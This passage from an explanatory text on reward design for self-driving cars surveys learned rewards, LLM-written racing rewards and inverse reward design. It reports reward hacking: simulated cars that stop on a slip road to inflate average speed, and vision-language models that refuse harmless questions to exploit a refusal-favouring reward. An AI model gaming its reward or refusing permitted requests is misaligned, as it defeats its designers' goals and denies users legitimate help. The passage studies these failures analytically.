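For example, when a car approaches a pedestrian who has nearly finished crossing, the raters might give 9 to a path that slows gently, 6 to one that stops completely and 3 to one that keeps its speed. A plan that slows gently gets 9 even if it differs slightly from the rated path. This is fairer than scoring a plan by its distance from a single human drive, because a scene can have several good paths.

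However, a good plan can get a low score if it resembles none of the three paths. *DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) also objects that the ratings are expensive and that Waymo has published no rubric, so it is unclear how a 7 differs from an 8.

*VL-DPO* (Xu, Jerfel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a general-purpose model could supply preferences that raise this score. The work started with a network trained on a large internal dataset to predict how vehicles move. For each scene, the network produced 12 possible paths for the next five seconds. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro received camera images from the current moment and the previous four seconds, overhead drawings of the 12 paths, and the car's speed and route. It answered a fixed series of questions about the scene and its risks, then picked the best path. Pairing this choice with each of the other 11 gave 11 comparisons for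 DPO.

The dataset had 2,037 scenes for training and 479 for testing. The table gives the RFS of the most central of the 12 predicted paths.

| Training after the initial network | RFS |
|---|---|
| None | 7.292 |
| DPO on Gemini's choices only | 7.443 |
| Imitating the path that raters scored highest | 7.844 |
| The same imitation, plus DPO on human preferences | 8.014 |
| The same imitation, plus DPO on Gemini's choices | 8.163 |

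The full method raised the score by 0.87, or 12 per cent. Nearly two-thirds of that gain came from imitating the top-rated human paths, before the method used any of Gemini's choices. Gemini's choices alone added only 0.15 and moved the predicted paths further from the top-rated ones. The raters' judgements therefore contributed the most, even though the method is meant to reduce the need for them.

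Xu and colleagues suggest that Gemini's choices beat human preferences because they gave 11 comparisons per scene instead of three. The experiment can't separate the effect of the number of comparisons from that of their quality. The human preferences did bring the predicted paths closer to the path that raters scored highest, with an average error of 2.67 metres against 2.88. Gemini was only slightly better than the network at picking paths. Its picks had an average RFS of 7.297, compared with 7.228 for the paths to which the network gave the highest probability.

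Yang and colleagues list other post-trained systems with an RFS between 7.56 and 7.99. Xu and colleagues warn, however, that their own results aren't comparable with the public leaderboard because they used different training data and inputs. They used RFS to test the policy, not as its reward, which avoids the risk of the policy learning to exploit the scoring rule.

### Where rules and human judgement disagree

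Song and colleagues looked for scenes where the extended NAVSIM score disagrees with people. They first scored the recorded drives, which were driven by trained operators. These drives averaged only 0.90 to 0.92 out of 1, though they should be nearly perfect if the score matched expert judgement. They scored almost perfectly on avoiding collisions and staying on the road surface, and lost most of their points on progress and lane keeping.

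The lane-keeping term falls to 0 if the car is more than half a metre from the centre of its lane for more than two seconds. A driver who moves over to leave room for a stopped vehicle can break this rule while driving well. The reference planner used for the progress term does not account for the wider context, so a driver who slows down out of caution also loses points.

The team collected 5,730 pairs of paths, each with one human path and one alternative. In some pairs, one path kept to its lane and the other made more progress. In the others, the human path made less progress than the alternative, and both had perfect scores on everything else. The study's main author judged all 1,166 pairs in the test set, and the team then compared these judgements with those of several automatic judges.

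| Judge | Agreement with the annotator |
|---|---|
| Extended NAVSIM score | 41.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, without extra training | 48.0% |
| GPT-5, without extra training | 55.2% |
| Image classifier trained on the pairs | 64.8% |
| DriveCritic, which is Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained on the pairs | 76.0% |

The rule-based score did worse than the 50 per cent expected from chance, but the team had selected scenes where it was likely to fail. In all 503 test pairs of the second kind, the alternative made more progress and was otherwise perfect, so it necessarily scored higher. The annotator preferred the human's path in 304 of these pairs, so the score was necessarily wrong on them. The result shows that scoring with fixed thresholds undervalues some sensible driving, but it doesn't show how often this happens on an ordinary trip.

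The annotator preferred the human's path in 912 of the 1,166 pairs, or 78 per cent. A judge that could recognise the human's path and always chose it would therefore do slightly better than DriveCritic's 76 per cent, but the table doesn't include this comparison. The training labels also encouraged choosing the human's path. For the first kind of pair, the team simply labelled that path as better, and for the second kind it used GPT-5's judgements. DriveCritic may have learned to recognise careful driving, or mainly human driving, which would make it less useful for judging a policy that drives better than people do.

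Only one person annotated the data, so we don't know how often a second expert would have agreed. When the team swapped the order of the two paths, DriveCritic's choice changed in about 18 per cent of pairs. A reward with that flaw would sometimes favour a path because of its position in the question.

### Describing what the car should avoid

In 2024, Ye and colleagues tried using pretrained models as a reward without collecting any human judgements. Their system, *LORD*, converts a description of the driving scene and a sentence into two lists of numbers, or vectors. The cosine similarity of the vectors is close to 1 when the scene and the sentence have similar meanings. An obvious reward would be similarity to "ego is driving safely", but safe driving can look like almost anything. They instead used the sentence "a collision is happening" and rewarded the car for being far from it:

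reward = 1 − similarity(scene, bad outcome)

The car earns 0.2 points per step if the similarity is 0.8 just before a crash, and 0.7 if the similarity is 0.3 on an open road.

They trained policies on a simulated four-lane motorway and tested them with more lanes and heavier traffic. A run counted as successful if the car survived 30 steps without a collision. In the heaviest traffic, each policy had 17 runs. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of successes:

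| Form of the scene description | Far from "collision" | Close to "driving safely" |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 11 | 5 |
| Video | 14 | 10 |
| Text | 10 | 4 |

Describing the bad outcome worked better in all three forms. The advantage over hand-written rewards is less clear. The baseline that earned points for survival and speed succeeded in 10 runs, and another that earned only a constant 0.2 points per step succeeded in 9. Only the video version was far ahead, but 17 runs are too few to be confident about a difference of four. The baseline with a speed reward travelled further before crashing or finishing than any of the three LORD versions, but a text version with an added speed reward travelled further still.

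The models relied heavily on input that the designers had prepared. The designers redrew the simulator's coloured rectangles as realistic cars so that the image and video models could interpret them. For the text version, a program calculated the time to collision and wrote a sentence warning of a crash when that time fell below a threshold. The language model was therefore measuring a danger that a hand-written rule had already detected. Ye and colleagues suggest adding sentences for other bad outcomes, such as running a red light. The designer would then have to weigh running a red light against a collision, as in any other reward with several terms.

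### A model that predicts the score

Calculating PDMS requires the exact position of every nearby vehicle and road edge, which many recordings lack. DriveReward, a 2026 system from Chen and colleagues, instead uses a one-billion-parameter model to predict the scores from a front-camera image, the car's speed and acceleration, its route command and a proposed path.

A simulator calculated the parts of PDMS for the training examples, another rule checked whether each path followed the route, and a larger model, Qwen3.5, judged whether it was legal. No human rated the examples. To give the reward model enough bad driving to learn from, the team added paths from other situations and from automated planners. On 5,000 test samples, the reward model's accuracy was 80.6 per cent on collisions, 81.2 per cent on leaving the road surface, 99.9 per cent on following the route and 97.6 per cent on legality.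 The legality figure measures agreement with Qwen3.5's kind of judgement, not whether the driving was actually legal.

Chen and colleagues then used the model to train a driving policy on Bench2Drive, a benchmark in the CARLA simulator where other traffic reacts to the car. All four policies in the table started from the same imitation training.

| Reward | Driving score | Routes completed successfully | Comfort |
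|---|---|---|---|
| None, imitation only | 40.2 | 14.5% | 42.9 |
| PDMS predicted by the model | 51.4 | 20.8% | 19.2 |
| PDMS calculated by rules | 55.0 | 25.0% | 14.8 |
| Calculated PDMS plus predicted route and legality scores | 57.1 | 27.2% | 11.4 |

The predicted reward achieved about three-quarters of the gain from the calculated one, even though the model was trained only on real-world recordings, not on CARLA. This makes it a useful substitute when the rules can't run, but otherwise it is better to keep the rules and use the model for what they leave out. The combined reward did best, but its lead of 2.1 points over the rules alone is small and comes from one comparison.

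Comfort fell sharply under every reward, and it fell most where the driving score rose most. The comfort term in PDMS does not prevent this because it is too easy to pass. On NAVSIM, policies trained with these rewards still scored about 100 on comfort. A model trained to predict PDMS has the same weakness.

The model was less useful for choosing among finished plans. When a planner proposed four paths per scene, always picking the best would have raised its average PDMS from 90.3 to 93.0, but the model's choices raised it only to 90.5. The model's average error on progress was 0.23. Since progress makes up five of the twelve points, that error alone can shift a predicted PDMS by almost 10 points out of 100, which is often more than the difference between four competent plans.

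### Having a language model write the reward

A language model can also write the reward as code, which engineers can read and test. Racing is a good test of this approach because finishing position measures success independently of the reward. Ma and colleagues compared their Gran Turismo agents with GT Sophy, which had beaten top human players after training on a reward that experts refined over a long period.

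Their instruction was to "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". In each of four rounds, GPT-4o wrote ten rewards, each a weighted sum of simpler terms. A filter based on the trajectory alignment coefficient kept five, and the team trained an agent on each for a fifth of the usual time. GPT-4.1 then compared the five agents in pairs, and a Bradley–Terry model turned its choices into a ranking. One researcher watched the best agent and wrote comments, which went into the next request to GPT-4o. After the last round, the team trained an agent on the chosen reward for the full time.

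They repeated the whole process ten times and tested the agents in four-lap races, which each agent started in last place behind 19 cars. An agent counted as finishing last if it spent too long touching other cars or off the track.

| Method | Agents within the conduct limits | Agents that beat GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten rewards per round, with human comments | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One reward per round, with human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
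| Ten rewards per round, with a language model's comments | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

A system that beats an expert-designed reward three times in ten saves its users a lot of work. But the human comments made a large difference, because without them most agents broke the conduct limits, the part of the instruction that finishing position doesn't measure.

GPT-4.1 was a fairly good judge, agreeing with people familiar with the game in 74.1 per cent of comparisons, while they agreed with one another in 78.5 per cent. But it relied heavily on numerical driving data, and its agreement fell to 63 per cent with video alone. The filter probably contributed little, because it needed about 100 comparisons to do clearly better than guessing and each round produced only ten.

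The language model's rewards were also very similar. When the researchers adjusted the weights to match the reward from their best agent, the correlation with it was close to 1 on average. The model had found suitable terms almost every time, and winning rewards differed from poor ones mostly in their weights. Designers who write driving rewards by hand also have difficulty choosing the weights.

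### What the designer still has to decide

One could conclude from these results that learning will eventually remove the need to design rewards. The best evidence is that people and models can recognise good driving that fixed rules penalise, such as moving over for a stopped vehicle. A learned reward can use that judgement without anyone listing every exception.

But each method leaves important decisions to the designer. Abbeel and Ng chose the features that described the car's situation, and Song and colleagues chose which pairs the annotator would judge. Peng and colleagues had a group of models write both the reward terms and a sequence of training tasks, but they chose success rate themselves as the measure the reward should improve. Even the conduct limits used to test the automatic rewards in the racing study came from GT Sophy, an agent that learned from a hand-written reward.

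Learned rewards are also harder to inspect. An engineer can read the CARLA formula and work out that two metres of progress offsets driving in the wrong lane. To inspect a neural network, the engineer has to run drives through it and look at the returns. The engineer can still use the earlier checks, comparing an arrival, a crash and a parked car and calculating how much crash risk is acceptable under the learned reward, but the results apply only to the drives tested.

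Researchers usually test a learned reward by holding back some of the human comparisons and counting how many it predicts correctly. If it gets 990 out of 1,000 right, the ten mistakes might concern trivial differences in braking, or they might be the only ten pairs with a pedestrian at night. Because the raters' judgments serve as the correct answers, the test also can't reveal a preference that all the raters share but cyclists would reject.

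For now, the most defensible approach is to combine hand-written rules with learned scores. Rules can cover what engineers know how to measure, such as collisions, and learned scores can cover the rest. Inverse reward design goes further and treats a hand-written reward as evidence about what its designer wanted. Someone still has to weight the parts of a combined reward, and Yang and colleagues report that teams usually tune these weights by hand.

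Ma and colleagues' last experiment shows how much harder it is to evaluate an agent without an agreed score. They asked their system for one agent that races in reverse and another that drifts as much as possible. Judging by the videos, the system produced each behaviour in a single attempt. But the team had no champion to compare these agents with, and they say they can't tell how close either one is to the best possible performance.

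## What optimisation does to a flawed reward

A flaw in a written reward can be harmless while a policy is weak and become serious as the policy improves. Suppose a reward adds points for progress and subtracts them for collisions, but has no term for following distance. An untrained policy speeds up and brakes almost at random, so it will sometimes end up too close to the car in front. A well-trained policy drives that close all the time, because closing a 20-metre gap earns it 20 metres of extra progress and it can brake quickly enough to avoid most crashes.

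### Four ways for a reward to fail

The car tailgates because the designer left a goal out of the reward. A written reward can also fail in other ways, and each needs a different repair.

| What goes wrong | Driving example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The designer leaves out a goal | The reward has no term for following distance, so the car tailgates | Add a term |
| A proxy stops tracking the goal | The reward is the average speed of traffic, and cars on a slip road stop so that the motorway stays fast | Measure something closer to the goal, such as journey time |
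| The scoring rule has a loophole | The rule checks a planned path only at three and five seconds, so the path can swerve in between | Change the rule |
| The car meets a situation the designer never considered | The shortest route goes through a flooded underpass, and the reward has no term for water | Test more situations, or make the car cautious in unfamiliar ones |

A proxy can fail even when the code measures it perfectly. In the slip-road example, the average speed rises, but some people never get home. A loophole is a gap in the scoring rule that lets a plan earn full points without doing what the designer meant to check. CoastRunners had both faults, because its score was a poor proxy for winning and its targets kept reappearing.

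The flooded underpass could also count as a missing goal, since nobody wrote a term for water. But a designer can notice tailgating on the first test drive, while a flood may not happen until years after the car goes on sale.

### When a higher score means worse behaviour

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when optimising a proxy could make behaviour worse. They compare two rewards by the expected return that each gives to a policy. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

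J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

J₁ is a policy's return under the written reward, and J₂ is its return under the true reward. The pair of rewards is hackable if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ raises J₁ and lowers J₂, and unhackable if no such switch exists. Ties are allowed, so the written reward in an unhackable pair can give two policies the same return even if one has a higher true return.

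In one of their examples, a robot chooses which rooms of a house to clean, and each clean room is worth 1 point to the owner. If the written reward gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom but nothing for the kitchen, the two rewards are an unhackable pair, because the robot can't raise its score by cleaning fewer rooms. If only the attic earns a point, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would prefer the two clean rooms.

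Unlike this robot's policy, most policies trained by reinforcement learning sometimes act at random, which makes an unhackable proxy much harder to find. Suppose a car has three options, and the designer's reward ranks them correctly but penalises crashes too little.

| Option | True reward | Written reward |
|---|---|---|
| Take a safe route and arrive | 10 | 10 |
| Stay parked | 0 | 0 |
| Take a dangerous route and crash | −50 | −20 |

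If the car always picks the same option, both rewards rank the policies in the same order. A policy that takes the safe route three times in four and the dangerous one otherwise has an expected written return of 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 20 = 2.5, which is better than staying parked. Its expected true return is 7.5 − 12.5 = −5, which is worse than staying parked, so the pair is hackable. This happens because the success rate at which driving is exactly as good as staying parked is 0.67 under the written reward and 0.83 under the true one. For any policy with a success rate between the two, the written reward favours driving and the true reward favours staying parked.

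Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in every environment with a finite number of states and actions. If the agent can use any policy, including random ones, a written reward is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return.

The proof relies on expected return being a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state. If policies are plotted as points on a map by these frequencies, those with equal return lie along straight lines. When two rewards have lines running in different directions, some change of policy raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. Only rewards with the same lines and the same direction of increasing return never conflict.

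The same result holds even when the agent can use only policies that are close to optimal, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. Finite sets of policies, such as the set of deterministic policies, are an exception. For these sets, Skalse and colleagues proved that there is always a useful proxy that is unhackable but doesn't rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. But a neural network can change the probability of each action by any small amount, so the exception rarely helps in training.

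Almost every driving reward must therefore be hackable, since nobody can write one that matches the true objective exactly, but this is a weaker warning than it seems. A pair counts as hackable even if the true return falls by only a thousandth of a point, or if the disagreement involves a policy that training would never produce. It also counts if the only problem is an excellent policy with a low written return, which is much less dangerous than a terrible policy with a high one. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable reward is far from certain to cause hacking. Experiments are needed to find out how often it does and how much damage follows.

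### The cars that stopped merging

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early set of such experiments in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They took four simulated tasks and wrote a true reward for each, plus nine flawed versions in total. They trained policies on the flawed rewards and measured the results with the true ones. To see what happens as agents become more capable, they varied the size of the neural networks by a factor of between 100 and 10,000, depending on the task.

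In the best-known task, cars from a slip road merge onto a motorway. A standard model of human driving controls most of the cars, and the trained policy controls the acceleration of a few. For each car it controls, the policy receives the positions and speeds of that car and the cars just ahead and behind. The true objective is to keep the average commute short and acceleration low. The flawed reward replaces commute time with the average speed of all the cars, which looks like a reasonable measure of traffic flow.

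Small networks learned to merge, slowing the motorway traffic slightly. Larger networks learned to stop on the slip road and never merge. This raised the average speed, because the many cars on the motorway no longer had to slow down for the few on the slip road.

In an invented example, one car joins 20 others from a slip road and all 21 then drive at 25 m/s, so the average speed is 25 m/s. If that car instead stops on the slip road and the other 20 continue at 28 m/s, the average over all 21 is 26.7 m/s. The written reward is higher in the second case, even though the stopped car's passengers are stuck.

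As the networks grew, the policy switched suddenly from merging to blocking at a certain size, and the true return dropped sharply while the written return rose. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition. An engineer who tested only the smaller networks would have seen cars merging properly and had no reason to expect blocking from the larger networks.

The table summarises how the nine flawed rewards performed as the networks grew.

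| Task | Flawed rewards | True return fell | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway traffic | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Restrictions during the COVID pandemic | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Atari game Riverraid | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Insulin for a patient with diabetes | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Some of the flawed rewards gave a goal too little weight. Others measured the wrong thing, such as average speed, or measured the right thing in too small an area. One traffic task, for example, rewarded speed only near the merge. A city that monitored only its motorways could similarly push congestion onto local streets.

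Other forms of capability mattered besides network size. In the traffic simulation, Pan and colleagues also rounded the policy's accelerations to coarser or finer steps. Finer steps gave the policy more precise control, but the written return stayed about the same and the true return fell. In the pandemic task, more testing of the population gave the policy better information, and the true return fell slightly.

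In most tasks, returns under the flawed and true rewards were positively correlated across simulated runs, yet training on the flawed reward could still lower the true return. A designer therefore can't rely on a proxy just because it usually rises and falls with the goal. The merging task with average speed as the proxy was the only one with a negative correlation, so it is not a typical example.

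They then tried to detect bad policies without using the true reward. Their detectors compared a policy's actions with those of a trusted policy that people had checked. A perfect detector would always give a bad policy a higher warning score than an acceptable one, and one that guessed at random would do so half the time. On the merging task with average speed, three detectors did so 53, 55 and 71 per cent of the time. Each fell below 60 per cent on at least one of the five tasks.

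These results show that more capable policies can exploit a flawed reward, but they are little evidence of how often this happens in practice, because the researchers wrote the flaws themselves. The networks were also tiny by current standards. In the merging task with average speed as the reward, the trusted policy had one hidden layer of four units.

Whether a result is a failure can also depend on whose objective counts as true. In the diabetes task, larger networks reduced the patient's medical risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because they took the position of a patient who needs the cheapest treatment, but a patient with good insurance might prefer the larger network's treatment.

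### When larger models exploit a reward less

Greater capability doesn't always make the problem worse. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 2 billion to 32 billion parameters to answer questions about images. The models had to answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones. One reward checked only the form of the answer and strongly favoured refusals, so a model could earn points by refusing harmless questions. A larger model then judged the answers.

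The judge classed 42.6 per cent of the smallest model's answers as reward hacking, but only 18.3 per cent of the largest model's, which is the opposite of the traffic result. Size didn't make up for the bad reward, though, since the judge also rated 54.9 per cent of the largest model's answers as worse than its answers before reinforcement learning. When the reward also compared answers with reference answers, the largest model's rate of reward hacking fell to 11.9 per cent and its share of worse answers fell to 26.4 per cent.

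The traffic policies learned from scratch, so a larger network may have been better able to learn to exploit the flawed reward. The image models had already learned to answer questions, and the larger ones may have behaved better from the start. This could explain the difference in results, but the tasks and rewards differ in so many other ways that comparing the two studies can't confirm it. The second study also used only one family of models and a judge from that family, with no large-scale check by people.

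### Two gaps in the Rater Feedback Score

In *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for loopholes in their reward, the Rater Feedback Score (RFS), before training a driving policy on it. The policy proposes 16 paths for each scene, two for each of eight manoeuvres such as turning left, changing lanes or slowing down. Training then makes the paths that score above the group's average more likely.

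A policy could exploit the standard score, RFS, in two ways. RFS compares a plan with the raters' paths only at three and five seconds, so a car could swerve at four seconds and lose no points if it was back in the right place at five. RFS also keeps only the best result from up to three rated paths. A policy could therefore learn to match whichever highly rated path is easiest to copy in the training scenes, without learning what makes a path good.

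To close the first gap, they scored the plan at every second from one to five. To close the second, they replaced the maximum with a weighted sum over all the rated paths:

score at one moment = Σ wₚ × yₚ × dₚ

Here yₚ is the raters' score for path p, and dₚ is higher the closer the plan is to that path. The weight wₚ is proportional to exp(τ × yₚ), and the weights add up to 1. A larger τ makes the sum favour the best-rated path more. For three paths scored 9, 6 and 3, the weights are about 0.64, 0.26 and 0.10 when τ is 0.3, and about 0.95, 0.05 and 0.002 when τ is 1. The weights depend only on the raters' scores, so the policy can't change them by moving closer to one path.

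The team trained on 338 recorded sequences and tested on another 100, always using the standard RFS for the test.

| Training reward | Best RFS on the test sequences |
|---|---|
| None, before reinforcement learning | 7.696 |
| Standard RFS | 7.990 |
| Scoring every second | 7.965 |
| Weighted sum, τ = 1 | 8.147 |
| Both changes, τ = 1 | 8.130 |
| Both changes, τ = 0.3 | 8.211 |

The weighted sum alone raised the score by 0.16, which fits the idea that the maximum had encouraged the policy to copy easy paths. Scoring every second made almost no difference to the score, but the test can't show whether it prevented swerving. The standard RFS also leaves out everything between three and five seconds, so a policy that swerved at four seconds would score just as well as one that didn't. To detect the swerve, the team would have had to measure the path between those two moments.

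The differences are also uncertain because the test covers only 100 sequences, and the researchers chose the checkpoint from each training run that scored highest on those same sequences. This makes every result after training look somewhat better than it would on new scenes.

In one of Lu and colleagues' training runs, the policy was trained only on the manoeuvre that another part of the system predicted for each scene. Its score on the training sequences kept rising, reaching 8.156, while its score on the test sequences fell. They regard this as the standard sign of reward hacking, but a general loophole in RFS would raise both scores because it exists in every scene. The falling test score suggests that the policy was fitting the particular paths in the training scenes too closely, which is a problem even when the reward is sound. The team anticipated the swerving loophole, but their results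 don't show that any policy used it.

The weighted sum could also have a loophole. Suppose a fallen branch is in the road and raters give 9 to passing it on either side. With only these two rated paths, each has a weight of 0.5. A plan that follows the left-hand path exactly, and is too far from the other to gain anything from it, scores 0.5 × 9 = 4.5. A plan that drives straight at the branch could have a closeness of 0.6 to both paths, and would then score 0.6 × 4.5 + 0.6 × 4.5 = 5.4. The standard maximum ranks the plans correctly, scoring them 9 and 5.4. Whether this happens depends on how quickly closeness falls with distance, but an engineer should check scenes like this before using the new reward.

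### Treating the written reward as evidence

Finding every flaw in advance is hard, so another approach is to build a car that doesn't follow its reward literally. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted. A designer usually writes a reward that works well in the situations they have in mind, so it is good evidence about how to behave in those and weak evidence about anything they didn't consider.

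Their method starts with a model of the designer. It assumes that a designer is more likely to write a reward that leads to good behaviour in the training situations, as judged by the true reward:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is the average true return of an agent that follows the written reward in the training situations. The constant β represents how skilled the designer is. At β = 0, every written reward is equally likely, and at a high β, the designer almost always picks the best one. Bayes' rule then turns this around:

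P(true reward | written reward) ∝ P(written reward | true reward) × P(true reward)

The last factor is the prior, which is how likely each true reward seemed before the designer wrote anything.

For example, suppose a robot has to cross a field of dirt and grass, and its designer can write either "avoid grass" or "ignore grass" as the reward. If the designer dislikes robots on the grass, "avoid grass" leads to a true return of 8 and "ignore grass" to 5. If the designer doesn't mind, the returns are 8 and 9, because going around the grass wastes time. With β = 1, a designer who dislikes robots on the grass writes "avoid grass" 95 per cent of the time, and one who doesn't mind writes it 27 per cent of the time. If both kinds of designer were equally likely at first, a robot that receives "avoid grass" should assign a 78 per cent chance to its designer disliking robots on the grass.

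Suppose the robot encounters lava, which was nowhere in the training field. A designer who hates lava and one who doesn't care about it would have had the same reasons to write "avoid grass". The written reward therefore gives no information about how the designer feels about lava, and the robot's uncertainty about this doesn't change, even though the formula gives lava a weight of zero.

Suppose the robot loses 1 point per step, and the route through the lava takes four steps while the route around it takes eight. The robot assigns equal probability to losing 0 or 6 more points for crossing the lava. Going through then has an average return of −7, against −8 for going around, so a robot that maximised the average would go through. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot plan for the worst case among the rewards it considers plausible. In the worst case, going through scores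 −10 and going around still scores −8, so the robot goes around.

The method was tested on simulated maps. The training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and 5 per cent of the test map was lava. The experiment compared how often a robot using the method entered a lava square with how often a robot that followed the written reward literally did.

In the two simplest versions, the robot had sensors that could distinguish lava from other ground. One version added lava to the test map. In the other, the robot had two sets of sensors that always agreed during training, but on the test map one set registered lava as grass and the other registered it as the target. The designer could have based the reward on either set, so a robot using inverse reward design had no reason to trust one over the other and went to a target that both recognised. The robot using inverse reward design reliably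 avoided the lava in both versions, while the literal robot was often misled.

The harder versions had no sensor for lava. Each type of ground produced its own pattern of 50 numbers, and the designer fitted a reward to examples of dirt, grass and the target. The robot still avoided lava when the designer fitted the reward directly to the numbers. Both robots did worse when a program first sorted each square into one of the three known types, because the program could label lava as the target. A car would have a similar problem with the flooded underpass if its vision system labelled the water as dry road.

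### Showing the designer difficult situations

A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar is safe in a field but not very useful on a road. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) instead uses the same model of the designer to look for situations where the written reward leaves the most doubt. The program shows these to the designer before the car goes on the road. The designer then writes a reward that works in the new situation, and the program updates its estimate and looks for another.

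The program chooses a situation by estimating how much the designer's answer would reduce its uncertainty. If all the plausible rewards lead to the same driving in a scene, the answer would rule none of them out. If half lead the car to overtake and half lead it to wait, the answer could rule out about half of them.

The method was tested on a simplified driving task in which a car has to merge into the left lane among traffic cones and other cars moving at constant speed. The reward is a weighted sum of six terms, covering speed, steering and acceleration, position in the lane, and distances from cars, obstacles and the edge of the road. The method was compared with showing the designer either random scenes or the hardest scenes, as measured by how close the cars and cones were.

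In the first experiment, a program with a known true reward took the designer's place. From six starting scenes, the method produced better driving in new scenes than either alternative. Some of its most useful scenes looked easy, such as a nearly empty road with two other cars, where the current reward led the car to crash.

The second experiment used 14 robotics experts from the researchers' own institution. Nobody knew the experts' true rewards, so He and Dragan counted how often the resulting car broke seven rules, including rules against colliding, leaving the road or stopping. Rewards designed with the method led to the fewest violations on average. The experts also rated the driving as worse in scenes the method proposed than in scenes chosen for difficulty, which suggests that the method was better at finding weaknesses.

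In several of the worst-rated scenes, the car broke none of the seven rules. In three of them, it narrowly avoided a collision. The rules don't prohibit tailgating either. A search for rule violations would have missed these cases, but the experts recognised the bad driving when they watched it. The results are encouraging, but the other cars never reacted to the merging one, and the experts worked with terms that the researchers had already chosen.

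### Computing time, imperfect designers and too much caution

Both methods need a great deal of computing time. To calculate how likely a designer was to write a particular reward, inverse reward design has to work out how the robot would behave under that reward and under each of the others the designer could have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used approximations, one of which treats the written reward as a set of imaginary demonstrations and applies inverse reinforcement learning to them. He and Dragan's method has to plan a drive for every plausible reward in every scene it considers. With 1,000 rewards and 100 scenes, it would need 100,000 plans before each question to the designer.

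This is feasible when computing a plan takes a fraction of a second, as it does for a simplified car among cars that never react. It takes too long when each reward needs a newly trained policy. *CLEAR* took about six days to train on one reward, so training it on 100 candidates one after another would take well over a year.

The methods also assume that the written reward works well in the situations the designer considered, apart from random mistakes. But more than half of the participants in Booth and colleagues' food-and-water study wrote rewards that failed to define the task, mostly by making the same mistake. A program built on this assumption would treat such a reward as strong evidence for the wrong goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognise that designers may make systematic errors and propose studying these errors with human participants.

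Even a perfect inference would reveal only what the designer wanted. If the designer cares more about passengers than cyclists, the inferred reward will give passengers more weight. The true reward also has to be among the candidates the program considers. He and Dragan let the designer add new terms along the way, but the program can propose only scenes its simulator can produce, so it can't ask the designer about the flooded underpass if the simulator has no floods.

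Planning for the worst case can also make a robot avoid good things. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold just as it would avoid lava. In one version of their planner, a robot that is very uncertain about its reward tries to stay where it is. They see this as an advantage, and for a robot in a field it often is. But a car that stops in the fast lane because it doesn't recognise something on the verge endangers everyone behind it.

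The crash penalty creates a similar problem on ordinary roads. As with demonstrations, trips the car can complete safely provide little evidence about the size of the penalty, so 500 and 2 million points both remain plausible. A car that plans for the worst case will use 2 million. Under the CARLA reward, it will refuse a 1 km trip with a one-in-1,000 risk of crashing, which it would accept if the penalty were 500. If the engineer allows for a penalty of 2 billion, the car will refuse almost every trip. The engineer therefore still has to decide how bad a crash could be, by setting the largest penalty the car considers.
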